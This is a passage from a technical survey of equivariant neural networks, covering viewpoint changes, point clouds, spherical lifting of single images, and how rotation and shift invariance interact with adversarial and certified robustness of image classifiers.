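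If the group is finite, averaging predictions over all transformed copies of the input at test time restores exact equivariance. For rotations in space, Bigi and colleagues suggest averaging over a grid of orientations, which reduces the error. For simulations of moving atoms, they recommend a method that needs less computation, which is to randomly rotate the whole system at each time step. Errors that depend on orientation then tend to cancel over a long run, although the prediction at any single step can still be wrong.

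## Changes of viewpoint

Moving a camera around an object brings new surfaces into view, so rotations in space act on the object but not on a single photograph of it. No image network can therefore be exactly equivariant to a general change of viewpoint. Designers can restore the group action by giving the network more than one photograph. They can also have the network predict the surfaces missing from a single photograph, but this loses most of the guarantee of equivariance.

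### Why no group acts on photographs

A mug whose handle points directly away from the camera looks identical in a photograph to a beaker of the same shape without a handle. If both objects are then rotated a quarter turn about the vertical axis, the mug's handle appears at the side and their photographs differ.

Let $s$ be an object, $gs$ the same object after a rotation $g$ in space, and $P(s)$ its photograph. For the group to act on photographs, there would have to be a rule $T_g$ with

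$$P(gs)=T_g\,P(s)$$

for every object. The mug $m$ and the beaker $b$ have $P(m)=P(b)$, so the rule would give $P(gm)=P(gb)$, which is false. The equivariance equation therefore can't even be written down for this rotation, because its left-hand side contains $T_g$.

The mug and the beaker share a view, so a classifier that gives one label to every view of the mug and one label to every view of the beaker must give both objects the same label. Exact invariance to viewpoint would force a classifier to give the same label to any two objects that look the same from some angle, so a useful classifier of single photographs has to give up exact invariance for such views.

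In practice a network can often predict the hidden side, since most objects resemble others in the training data and many are roughly symmetric. The prediction may be very good, but it is learned from the data, and the architecture can't guarantee its accuracy.

### Where the old picture determines the new one

There are three exceptions. The simplest is roll, where the camera turns about its line of sight and the picture rotates by the same angle. *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (Howell, Klee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the symmetry shrinking from SO(3), all rotations of space, to SO(2), rotations within the image plane. The planar networks in the earlier sections handle roll, apart from the effects of cropping and interpolation.

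The camera can also turn about its own centre. Each pixel records the light that arrives along one ray through that centre, and turning the camera changes which pixel records a ray but not what the ray hits. On a flat sensor, the size of the resulting shift varies across the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, panning by 10 degrees moves an object at the centre of the picture by 176 pixels, and another 10 degrees moves it a further 188. Some rays also leave the frame. A panorama contains all the rays, so the camera's rotations act on it exactly. Esteves gives the segmentation of panoramic images as an application in which the outputs strictly follow the camera.

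In *Equivariant Multi-View Networks*, Esteves, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this symmetry to recognise types of room from panoramas. They cut each panorama into 12 overlapping views and combined them with convolutions over the group of 12 rotations about the vertical axis. Accuracy averaged over the room types was 53.8 percent. Pooling the same views without regard to their order gave 51.9 percent, and an earlier network that processed the panorama as one image reached 41.0 percent.

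The third exception is a flat scene, such as a painting or a road sign. Let $X$ be a point in the first camera's coordinates and $X'=RX+t$ the same point in the second camera's coordinates, where $R$ is a rotation and $t$ depends on how far the camera moved. If every point lies on a plane $n^\top X=d$, where $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the plane and $d$ its distance from the first camera, then

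$$X'=\Big(R+\frac{t\,n^\top}{d}\Big)X.$$

A pixel at $(x,y)$ lies in the direction $(x,y,f)$, where $f$ is the focal length, so this one matrix maps every pixel of the first picture to its place in the second. If $t=0$, the camera only turns about its centre, and the formula doesn't depend on the plane or its distance. Otherwise, distance affects how far each point shifts in the picture. When a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves one metre sideways, a sign 10 metres ahead shifts by 100 pixels and one 20 metres ahead by 50.

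Matrices of this kind form a group if we ignore overall scale. A network could in principle be invariant to this group, but the group is too large for many tasks. It can turn any convex quadrilateral into any other, so an invariant network could not tell a square sign from a long rectangular one by its outline.

### Point clouds and volumes

A depth sensor or a scanner measures points in space, and a rotation acts on their coordinates directly. Litany, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Neurons*, built a simple equivariant network for such data. Each unit holds a vector with three components instead of a single number, so a layer's features form a matrix $V$ with one row per unit. Rotating the object replaces $V$ by $VR$. A linear layer multiplies from the other side, and the two operations commute:

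$$W(VR)=(WV)R.$$

The layer can't include a bias, because a constant vector would not turn with the object.

A nonlinearity that sets negative components to zero fails for arrows, as an earlier example showed, because the coordinate axes stay fixed while the object turns. Litany and colleagues instead let the network compute a direction $k$ from the features. If a vector $q$ has a negative component along $k$, the layer removes that component. Otherwise it leaves $q$ unchanged. With $q=(3,-4,0)$ and $k=(0,2,0)$, the result is $(3,0,0)$. After a quarter turn about the third axis, $q$ is $(4,3,0)$, $k$ is $(-2,0,0)$ and the result is $(0,3,0)$, which is the old result turned by the same angle.

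To discard the pose at the end, the network computes three further vectors $T$ that also turn with the object. The products

$$(VR)(TR)^\top=VRR^\top T^\top=VT^\top$$

do not depend on the rotation. In effect the network reads its features in a coordinate system attached to the object. The lengths of the vectors would also be invariant, but they would lose the angles between them. The table of all inner products $VV^\top$ keeps the angles, but its size grows with the square of the number of units.

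The test used ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 classes. "Upright" in the table means the objects rotated only about the vertical axis.

| Network | Trained and tested upright | Trained upright, tested in any rotation | Trained and tested in any rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 19.6% | 74.7% |
| DGCNN | 90.3% | 33.8% | 88.6% |
| Spherical network | 88.9% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
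| Tensor field network | 88.5% | 85.3% | 87.6% |
| PointNet with vector neurons | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| DGCNN with vector neurons | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% |

PointNet and DGCNN, two ordinary networks for point clouds, fail badly on rotations absent from their training data. Their vector versions lose no accuracy on such rotations, but they are less accurate than the originals on upright objects, by 0.8 points for DGCNN and 8.4 points for PointNet.

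In the last column, where DGCNN trained on arbitrary rotations, it came within 1.6 points of its equivariant version. Most of the gap in the middle column therefore comes from missing training data, which augmentation can supply. After such training, the equivariant version kept a somewhat larger lead in a task that assigns each point to a part of the object (81.4 compared with 78.6 on a measure of overlap). It also had at most about two-ninths as many parameters as DGCNN.

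The spherical network in the table is the design with ring-shaped filters described earlier. It projects each object onto a sphere around it, so it also needs the full shape. Its convolutions are equivariant, yet it lost 12 points on unseen rotations. Errors from sampling the shape on a spherical grid are a likely cause, though the comparison does not isolate their effect.

These results also overstate the benefit of depth data in one respect. ModelNet40 supplies points from the whole surface of an object, whereas a depth camera in one position records only the near side. When the object turns, part of that side disappears and new points come into view, so the second scan isn't a rotated copy of the first. Depth therefore restores the group action exactly only when the scan is complete or when a program merely changes the coordinate system of an existing scan. With a partial scan, the mug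 and the beaker are as hard to tell apart as before.

### Many cameras around one object

Photographing an object from all sides solves the problem of hidden surfaces. Esteves and colleagues place up to 60 virtual cameras around an object, each corresponding to one of the 60 icosahedral rotations. If the object makes one of these rotations, each camera takes the picture that another camera took before the rotation. The rotation therefore acts on the set of pictures by reordering them, although it does not act on any single picture.

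An ordinary image network turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers. Together, the 60 lists form a function on the rotation group. Three group-convolution layers process this function in the same way that a p4 layer processes its four rotation slots. Averaging over the group then gives the invariant output.

A simpler method pools the 60 lists straight away. Reordering the cameras doesn't change that result either, so both methods are equally invariant to the 60 rotations. But the simpler one discards information about which views were neighbours, the same kind of loss that early pooling caused in the planar networks of 2016.

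On ModelNet40 with every object in a random orientation, the group convolutions classified 91.00 percent of the objects correctly and simple pooling 90.68 percent, a difference of about eight objects out of 2,468. The gain was larger in retrieval, which ranks all objects by similarity to a given one. Mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, rose from 78.2 to 82.6 percent. The training objects also had random orientations, so these figures can't be compared with the middle column of the table above.

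The method requires many pictures taken from known positions. After training with views randomly missing, accuracy was 89.5 percent with 30 of the 60 views, 88.3 percent with ten and 82.8 percent with five. In a separate test on upright objects, random errors in the camera angles lowered accuracy from 94.0 to 92.7 percent when their standard deviation was 15 degrees, and to 81.0 percent when it was 45 degrees. Esteves and colleagues acknowledge that real cameras may be difficult to arrange in this way. A factory could mount cameras around a conveyor belt, but a car's cameras capture a pedestrian from only one side.

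### Lifting one photograph to a sphere

Some designs accept a single photograph and let the network construct features on which rotations of space can act. Klee, Biza and colleagues (2022), in *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images*, proceed in four steps:

1. A network equivariant to quarter turns converts the photograph into an 8 × 8 feature map.
2. The program lays this map over the front half of a sphere and leaves the back half empty.
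3. It compares the result, in each of the 60 icosahedral rotations, with a learned pattern that covers the whole sphere and stores what the object looks like from all sides.
4. It pools over the 60 rotations to choose a class, or uses the best-matching rotation to estimate the object's pose.

The second step reverses the orthographic projection $P(x,y,z)=(x,y)$. On a sphere of radius 1, it maps a feature at (0.6, 0) in the picture to (0.6, 0, 0.8), on the side facing the camera.

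The network is exactly equivariant to the 60 rotations from the sphere onwards, but the step from photograph to sphere is not. Suppose the sphere makes a quarter turn about its vertical axis. The feature moves to (0.8, 0, −0.6), on the far side, and part of the empty half now faces the camera. A new photograph of the turned object would fill that part with features of a surface that the first photograph did not show. The turned sphere and the sphere made from the new photograph match only as far as the network has learned to match them. Klee and colleagues therefore call the whole model approximately equivariant and list its reliance on learned symmetry as a limitation.

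*3D Equivariant Pose Regression via Direct Wigner-D Harmonics Prediction* (2024) uses the same projection and describes its pose network as SO(3)-equivariant, which is true of the layers after the lift.

Howell and colleagues worked out every linear map from picture to sphere that respects the one symmetry the two share, which is roll. Their result is easiest to see for a feature of degree 1, a vector in space. When the camera rolls, the component along the line of sight stays the same and the other two turn like an arrow in the plane. A planar steerable network can therefore supply the vector from one feature of rotation frequency 0 and one of frequency 1. In general, a feature of degree $\ell$ splits into the frequencies from $-\ell$ to $\ell$, and the map has the form

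$$[\Phi(f)](\hat n)=\sum_\ell Y_\ell(\hat n)^\top\int F_\ell(r)\,f(r)\,dr.$$

Here $f$ is the planar feature map, $\hat n$ a point on the sphere, $Y_\ell$ the spherical harmonics of degree $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ a trainable steerable kernel with those frequencies. Orthographic projection is a special case. The learned version can also place features on the back of the sphere. Howell and colleagues suggest this may help with objects such as bicycles and chairs, whose far side is partly visible.

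The theorem determines the form of the linear lift, but it does not prove that photographs from two viewpoints produce rotated copies of the same features. No theorem could prove this, because the mug and the beaker are counterexamples.

Klee and colleagues tested how much the lift helps recognition, using single pictures of ModelNet40 objects taken from random directions. They compared it with an ordinary network and with one invariant only to quarter turns of the picture.

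| Network | One grey picture | One depth picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.0% | 76.5% |
| Invariant to quarter turns of the picture | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| Lifted to the icosahedron | 76.4% | 81.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the planar symmetry, which acts on the images themselves. The lift adds 1.3 points for greyscale images and 1.1 for depth images. Training included random viewpoints, so the table doesn't show how well the networks would perform if trained only on upright objects.

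The lift helped more with pose estimation. Removing the icosahedral convolution raised the typical error from 13.5 to 18.3 degrees with 60 training pictures per object, and from 16.7 to 45.5 degrees with 15. The spherical structure seems to make up for views missing from the training set.

Comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret. On cars, the lifted network had a median error of 5.4 degrees, while the image-based alternatives had errors between 41 and 100 degrees. Klee and colleagues attribute part of such gaps to their network's prediction method, which first chooses among 60 rotations and then refines the choice. The alternatives predict one rotation directly and are heavily penalized for confusing front and back.

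A single predicted pose is also the wrong output when a photograph fits several poses, as when a mug's handle is hidden. The successor method, *Image to Sphere* (Klee, Biza and colleagues, 2023), returns a probability for every rotation. Howell and colleagues kept this output and made the lift to the sphere learnable. On PASCAL3D+, a set of real photographs of 12 kinds of object, their median error averaged 9.2 degrees, compared with 9.8 for the fixed projection and 9.4 for the best competitor without a spherical lift. These differences are small, and their method's error rose to 10.2 degrees with a smaller image network.

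### Ordinary classifiers in unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether the unusual poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, in the renders of traffic objects from the first section, would fool other networks. Of these poses, 99.9 percent fooled AlexNet and 99.4 percent fooled ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3. 75.5 percent fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs.

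The first two numbers are less striking than they look. If a second network fails on about 97 percent of random poses, as Inception-v3 does, it will also fail on about 97 percent of the poses that fool the first network, even if the two networks' errors are independent. The overlap still matters for system design, because a vote among such classifiers would correct almost none of these errors.

The experiment dates from 2018, and the tests by Ollikka and colleagues in the first section suggest that the best systems have improved a great deal since then. The improvement presumably comes from training, because no architecture can impose this symmetry on single photographs.

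Renders also differ from photographs, so several datasets collect real images. ObjectNet and OOD-CV contain photographs with uncommon viewpoints, poses and shapes. Any of these may cause a network to do badly, so the overall score doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) raises another limitation, that a fixed collection of images cannot reveal the viewpoint at which a network does worst.

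### Searching for bad viewpoints and training on them

An attack called ViewFool searches for the viewpoints where a classifier performs worst. It first fits a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model that can render an object from new positions, to photographs of a real object taken from many sides. It then looks for a distribution of camera positions from which the classifier fails. A term in the objective rewards spread-out distributions, so the search doesn't settle on one exact position that a real camera would almost never occupy.

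ViewFool searches for viewpoints that cause errors, much as the grid of 775 rotations and shifts does for flat pictures, but it can't try every viewpoint. A camera has three angles and three coordinates, so even ten values for each would require a million renders per object. If ViewFool finds no errors, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model is robust to changes of viewpoint.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* criticises ViewFool for finding too little variety. A classifier may fail on a chair both from below and from behind, and training only on views from below would leave the other weakness in place. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, search instead for a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, which can cover separate regions at once. In simplified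 form, their training method solves

$$\min_W\ \sum_i\ \max_{p_i}\ \mathbb E_{v\sim p_i}\,\ell\big(f_W(I_i(v)),\,y_i\big),$$

where $I_i(v)$ is the picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, $y_i$ its class, $p_i$ the mixture of viewpoints and $f_W$ the classifier with weights $W$. The inner step finds views that the current classifier gets wrong, and the outer step trains on them. This is the viewpoint version of training on the worst of ten rotations, and like that method it works with ordinary architectures.

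Ruan and colleagues report that training on viewpoints found by a search significantly improves the viewpoint robustness of various classifiers. They used the same search to build ImageNet-V+, a large benchmark of difficult viewpoints. Good results on the benchmark may therefore partly reflect training on the kinds of viewpoints this search tends to find, and photographs chosen differently would be a stronger test.

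The certification method ViewRS gives a radius within which the viewpoint can change without changing the prediction. Unlike the exact invariance of a p4 network, this radius has to be computed for each object, which requires a way to produce the object's other views. If those views come from a reconstruction, the certificate is only as reliable as the reconstruction. A vehicle that meets an unfamiliar object has only one side of it in view and no model from which to produce the other views.

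The experiments with equivariant networks in this section used computer-drawn objects or panoramas of rooms, or tested pose estimation, while ObjectNet and ImageNet-V+ test the classification of objects in ordinary pictures. Comparing their scores therefore can't show whether a spherical lift or viewpoint-adversarial training protects a classifier better. Training both on the same views and testing them on the same pictures would answer that question.

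## Small pixel perturbations

A pixel attack changes each value in an image by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Such a perturbation is almost never a rotation or a shift, so equivariance doesn't directly protect against it. Published results conflict on whether equivariance helps indirectly or does harm.

### How few directions a symmetry controls

Let $f$ be a class score that stays the same when the image rotates by any angle $t$, so that $f(T_tx)=f(x)$. Differentiating at $t=0$ gives

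$$\nabla f(x)\cdot v=0,\qquad v=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}T_tx.$$

The vector $v$ gives the rate at which each pixel changes as the image begins to rotate, and the score has zero slope in that direction. Horizontal and vertical shifts give one such direction each. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so invariance to all plane rotations and shifts fixes the slope in at most 3 directions and leaves at least 3,069 free. Adding scaling and shear raises the maximum number of fixed directions to 6.

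This barely limits an attacker. If the most damaging direction for a network is unrelated to the three fixed directions, removing its components along those three shortens it by about 0.05 percent.

A finite group doesn't fix the slope in any direction, because its transformations can't be made arbitrarily small. For quarter turns, the chain rule gives $\nabla f(T_gx)=T_g\nabla f(x)$. This relates the gradient at an image to the gradient at the turned image, but allows both to be as large as training makes them. (The exception is an image that a quarter turn leaves unchanged, whose gradient must have the same symmetry.)

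Averaging over the group can still help. If a network averages its score over four quarter turns, the gradient of the averaged score is the average of the four gradients, each rotated back to the original orientation. If these gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, their average is half as long as each one. An attacker then needs roughly twice the perturbation to close the same gap between two class scores. But averaging four unrelated networks would have the same effect under the same conditions, and the benefit disappears if the four gradients point the same way.

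### A claim of robustness without adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which perturbs images to fool the network during training and teaches it to classify them correctly. It requires much more computation than standard training and often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) proposes equivariant layers as an alternative.

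They used two attacks. FGSM changes the image in a single step based on the gradient of the network's error, and PGD takes several smaller steps. Their most symmetric network had ten convolutional layers, all equivariant to quarter turns. On CIFAR-10, it classified 64.96 percent of images correctly under a PGD attack of size 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a size of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

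An appendix compares this network with an ordinary one that had adversarial training:

| Attack size | Equivariant network, accuracy under PGD | Adversarially trained network, accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.02 | 58.87% | 60.4% |
| 0.03 | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.80% | 42.1% |

The adversarially trained network did better at every perturbation size in the table. But under FGSM, the weaker attack, the equivariant network led by 1.0 points at size 0.03 and by 2.9 points at 0.05. Coming this close to the adversarially trained network would be a very good result for a network trained without attacks.

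The result needs stronger tests before anyone relies on it. PGD follows the network's gradient, which may not lead to a damaging perturbation even when one exists nearby. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for rotations that cause errors, ten random tries did more damage than 200 gradient steps. An attack that doesn't use the gradient would show whether the equivariant network resists perturbations or PGD just fails to find the damaging ones. The paper reports no such attack and doesn't state how many steps PGD took.

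Wang, Uddin and colleagues also tested hybrids, which have equivariant layers in their early stages and ordinary convolutions after that. In the parallel hybrids, an ordinary branch and one or two equivariant branches replace the first layer, and the network concatenates their features. With ten layers, the hybrid with an ordinary, a rotation and a scale branch was the most robust of these designs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A second hybrid had the same three branches but added their features with learned weights. Its accuracy fell below 15 percent under FGSM and to almost nothing under PGD at the larger attack sizes. Since both hybrids contain the same equivariant layers, those layers alone can't explain why the first was more robust.

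The ranking also changed on CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images, each with one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur or noise. The table gives the average accuracy over the 19 kinds when an attacker perturbs these images further.

| Network | Attack size 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Hybrid with rotation branch | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
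| Hybrid with rotation and scale branches | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rotation branch nearly doubled accuracy at the smallest perturbation size, but only to 13.59 percent, slightly better than guessing among ten classes. The hybrid that had done best on clean images did worse than the ordinary network here. At size 0.04, all three were almost always wrong.

### Problems with the theory behind the claim

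The paper also offers a theoretical explanation. Its first theorem states that an equivariant network's gradient has the same length at every point of an orbit. This is correct for quarter turns, which only rearrange pixels, but the gradients can all be large. For example, the function $\sin(1000\,m)$, where $m$ is the image's mean brightness, is exactly invariant to quarter turns. Its gradient has the same length at all four orientations, yet changing every pixel by 0.003 can move the function from about −1 to about 1.

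The proof then treats the gradient at the image as the largest in the image's neighbourhood. But an attacker can move anywhere in that neighbourhood, and equivariance doesn't prevent the gradient from being much larger elsewhere in it.

A second theorem splits a perturbation into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. The network's gradient should vary little along the orbit and much more away from it. This argument needs a continuous group, but the networks in the experiments used quarter turns, for which the orbit is four separate images with no direction to move along. Even for a continuous group, according to the proof, equivariance does not constrain the gradient away from the orbit, and nearly all pixel perturbations lead away from it.

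The paper also describes its robustness bounds as certified under CLEVER, but CLEVER only estimates such bounds. It divides the gap between two class scores by the largest gradient length near the image, which it estimates from samples. If the gap is 2 and CLEVER estimates the largest gradient length as 4, the bound implies that no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the order of the two classes. If the true maximum is 10, this is guaranteed only for perturbations shorter than 0.2.

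Finally, the theorems don't apply to the hybrids. When the image is rotated, the features of an ordinary branch don't change according to a fixed rule, so a network that includes one isn't equivariant as a whole.

### When shift invariance reduces robustness

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion for shifts. In its simplest example, the task is to tell apart two images of $d$ pixels each, both with a grey background of value 0. One image has a single white pixel of value 1, and the other has a single black pixel of value −1.

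A linear classifier computes $w\cdot x$ for a weight vector $w$ of length 1 and compares the result with a threshold. Without shifts, the best $w$ puts all its weight on the dot. Each image is then at distance 1 from the decision boundary, and the attacker has to erase the dot completely.

Now suppose the classifier must give every wrap-around shift of an image the same label. Averaged over all shifts, the score is

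$$\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

The gap between the two classes can't exceed the difference between their average scores, which is largest when all the weights are equal. The best classifier therefore uses only the total brightness, which is 1 for one image and −1 for the other. An attacker can reach the boundary by darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by $1/d$, a perturbation of length $1/\sqrt d$. For a 28 × 28 image, this length is 1/28, and each pixel changes by 1/784 of the dot's brightness.

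Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with average pooling learns the same boundary. Trained networks of ordinary width also came close to the predicted distance of $1/\sqrt d$.

Most of this loss, however, comes from averaging, not from invariance. A classifier that adds the largest and smallest pixel values and checks the sign of the sum is just as invariant to shifts. The sum is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. An attacker has to lower the white dot to 0.5 and some other pixel to −0.5, a perturbation of length 0.71 however large the image is. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both images, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only $\sqrt2$ apart. In this example, invariance reduces the safe distance from 1 to 0.71, and averaging reduces it further to $1/\sqrt d$.

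Experiments on real images also found that more invariant networks were less robust. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, fully connected networks had about the same ordinary accuracy as shift-invariant convolutional networks but withstood PGD attacks better, especially large ones. The fully connected networks tested for consistency gave an image the same label after a random shift only 16 to 21 percent of the time.

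In a more controlled test, Singla and colleagues trained networks with a single layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the digit image, and varied only the wrap-around padding. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With 28 pixels of padding, each filter is applied at many positions. Consistency under shifts rose from 18 to 98 percent, and robustness fell. But more padding also makes the network pool over more positions, so the test doesn't separate the effect of invariance on robustness from that of pooling.

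The comparisons between large networks are harder to interpret because the networks differ in many ways besides shift consistency, any of which could affect robustness. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less consistent under shifts than other convolutional networks (78 percent compared with over 85) and more robust. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 78 and 84 percent, were more robust than two ResNets with 87 and 88 percent.

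The effect can reverse on synthetic data. Singla and colleagues made signals of 2,000 numbers and measured the average length of the perturbation needed to change a network's answer, so larger values in the table mean more robustness.

| Data | Signals per class | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perpendicular signals | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random perpendicular signals | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
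| Sine and cosine waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Shifting a random signal produces copies that together span all 2,000 dimensions, and the network has to fit its decision boundary around all of them. A shifted wave is just a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, which are already in the data. With waves, the invariant network was two to three times as robust as the fully connected one.

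The number of dimensions may matter only because it affects the gap between the classes. In a further test with fully connected networks, the average distance fell from 0.106 with 50 signals to 0.060 with 200. When each class was given a strong component of its own, the average distance rose to between 0.170 and 0.181 and barely changed with the number of signals.

### The trade-off with spatial robustness

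A network may also lose pixel robustness as it becomes more robust to rotations and shifts. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues prove a quantitative trade-off of this kind in a simple statistical setting. Part of the proof uses a cyclic code, a set of bit strings that contains every shifted copy of each of its members. Any two strings in this code differ in at least three-eighths of their positions. The paper's supplement considers perturbations that change no coordinate by more than $4/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. This limit is 0.04 for 10,000 coordinates and shrinks as $d$ grows.

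The trade-off also appears in trained networks. Singla and colleagues report that when Kamath and co-workers used augmentation to make ordinary and group-equivariant networks more invariant to rotation, both kinds became less robust to pixel attacks. Wang, Uddin and colleagues replaced ordinary layers with equivariant ones without varying the amount of rotation in the training data, so their results don't directly conflict with this finding. An equivariant network could be more robust than an ordinary one and still lose robustness when it trains on more rotations.

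Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, studied the reverse effect, that of pixel robustness on spatial robustness. They trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 that other researchers had built to contain mainly features that survive pixel attacks. Training on these images improved accuracy under PGD but reduced it under rotations and shifts. This was true even of p4m networks and two other architectures designed to handle spatial transformations.

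The altered images also lowered a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 94.84 to 84.75 percent, so part of the spatial loss may reflect a weaker classifier. Still, the experiment shows that features that resist pixel attacks need not help with rotations, which agrees with earlier results from Engstrom and colleagues.

*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, 2026) identifies one fragile feature that an equivariant model can rely on. It analyses a quantum classifier that samples an image on rings around its centre. Because the classifier is invariant to rotation, its output depends only on correlations within and between rings, including each ring's average brightness. The researchers attacked ordinary networks trained on similar data and applied the resulting perturbations to the classifier.

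The model was vulnerable mainly where it relied on the ring averages, and that reliance varied greatly between datasets. Removing the part of the model's output that uses the averages substantially improved robustness. An attacker can shift a ring average, like the total brightness in the example with the dots, by changing every pixel slightly in the same direction. However, these attackers had no access to the quantum model, and a direct attack might find other weaknesses.

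### When the network should have changed its answer

The errors discussed so far occur when a network's output changes but the true class doesn't. A network can also make the opposite error, giving the same output for an image after its true class has changed. Such an image is called an invariance-based adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that ordinary classifiers make this error on a large scale.

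One invertible network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, so every list corresponds to exactly one image. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. Its error rate was 29.5 percent, similar to ResNet-18's 30.4 percent.

Running the network backwards on the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another produced an image that looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. Almost everything a person would use to recognise the object was in the numbers that the classifier ignored. A gradient search found similar examples for a standard ResNet-152, so the problem isn't specific to networks that can be run backwards.

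Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the class on the training data, but not for using the remaining evidence. Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. If the main network succeeds completely, the class scores must contain all the information about the class. The theoretical guarantee also requires assumptions about how an attacker may change the data.

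Training for pixel robustness can cause excessive invariance too. Suppose a small change turns a picture of one digit into another, and the network is certified robust to all changes of that size around the original. The network must then give both pictures the same label, so it is wrong about at least one of them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrates such failures in provably robust models. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only if the true class stays the same within it.

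A complete invariant removes one source of these errors. Max pooling can merge the orbits of two different objects, and no later layer can then separate them. The quantum model has a similar weakness because its correlations don't record the relative phases of different angular frequencies. A program can therefore scramble the pattern around every ring without changing the model's output. A bispectrum would detect most such changes because it compares phases across frequencies.

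But the layers after the invariant can still discard information that it preserves. The network that can be run backwards keeps every detail of the image until the final step and still fails. In Sanborn and Miolane's digit network, the triple correlation passes 360 numbers to a small classifier, which reduces them to ten scores. Many different sets of 360 numbers must therefore give the same ten scores. The metamer searches described earlier matched the 360 numbers rather than the final scores, so they couldn't reveal this kind of failure.

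### Certificates that combine orbits and perturbations

The usual definition of pixel robustness doesn't suit equivariant tasks. Suppose a program predicts a drone's path from its camera image. If the image makes a quarter turn, the predicted path should turn with it, but the usual definition would count this as a large and unwanted change. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, therefore propose a definition that undoes the transformation before comparing outputs. A prediction $f(x)$ is robust if

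$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\,(T'_g)^{-1}f(T_gx')\big)\le\delta$$

for every group element $g$ and every input $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The attacker may perturb the input slightly and then apply any transformation in the group. With no perturbation ($\varepsilon=0$), $\delta$ limits the equivariance error. With no transformation, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness.

This definition covers the inputs whose orbits lie within $\varepsilon$ of the orbit of $x$, using the distance between orbits from the section on stability. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that this is the only distance with three natural properties. It is the same for every transformed copy of $x'$, it never exceeds the ordinary distance, and it is the largest distance with both of these properties.

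For outputs, the definition undoes exactly the transformation that the attacker applied. Taking the smallest distance over all transformations would be too lenient, because a program that turned the drone's path by a random angle would then count as perfectly robust.

If the network is exactly equivariant, the new definition is no harder to satisfy than the old one, because

$$(T'_g)^{-1}f(T_gx')=(T'_g)^{-1}T'_g\,f(x')=f(x').$$

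An ordinary certificate therefore also covers the transformed inputs. For a 32 × 32 image and a network exactly invariant to quarter turns and wrap-around shifts, a certificate of radius $\varepsilon$ covers a ball of that radius around each of up to 4,096 images. Equivariance adds balls but doesn't enlarge any of them, so robustness to pixel perturbations still has to come from something else.

This result is especially useful when distances between orbits are hard to compute. For two graphs, the distance is the number of links that must be added or removed after matching their nodes in the best way. Deciding whether this distance is below a given limit is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A certificate for a model that ignores node numbering avoids this calculation.

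Few certification methods work directly on equivariant architectures, so Schuchardt and colleagues use randomised smoothing, the noise-based approach behind TSS. The smoothed network stays equivariant if the noise and the way its outputs on the noisy copies are combined are both compatible with the group. Independent noise from the same distribution in every pixel works for quarter turns, which only rearrange the pixels. For arbitrary rotations in space, the noise must also have the same spread in every direction, which is possible with Gaussian noise.

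Combining the outputs needs similar care. A majority vote works for class labels, but taking the median of each coordinate fails for vectors because the result may not rotate with the points. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the coordinate median (0, 0), but if we rotate them by 45 degrees, take the median and rotate back, we get (0.5, 0.5). For vectors, the researchers use the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, because this ball rotates with the points.

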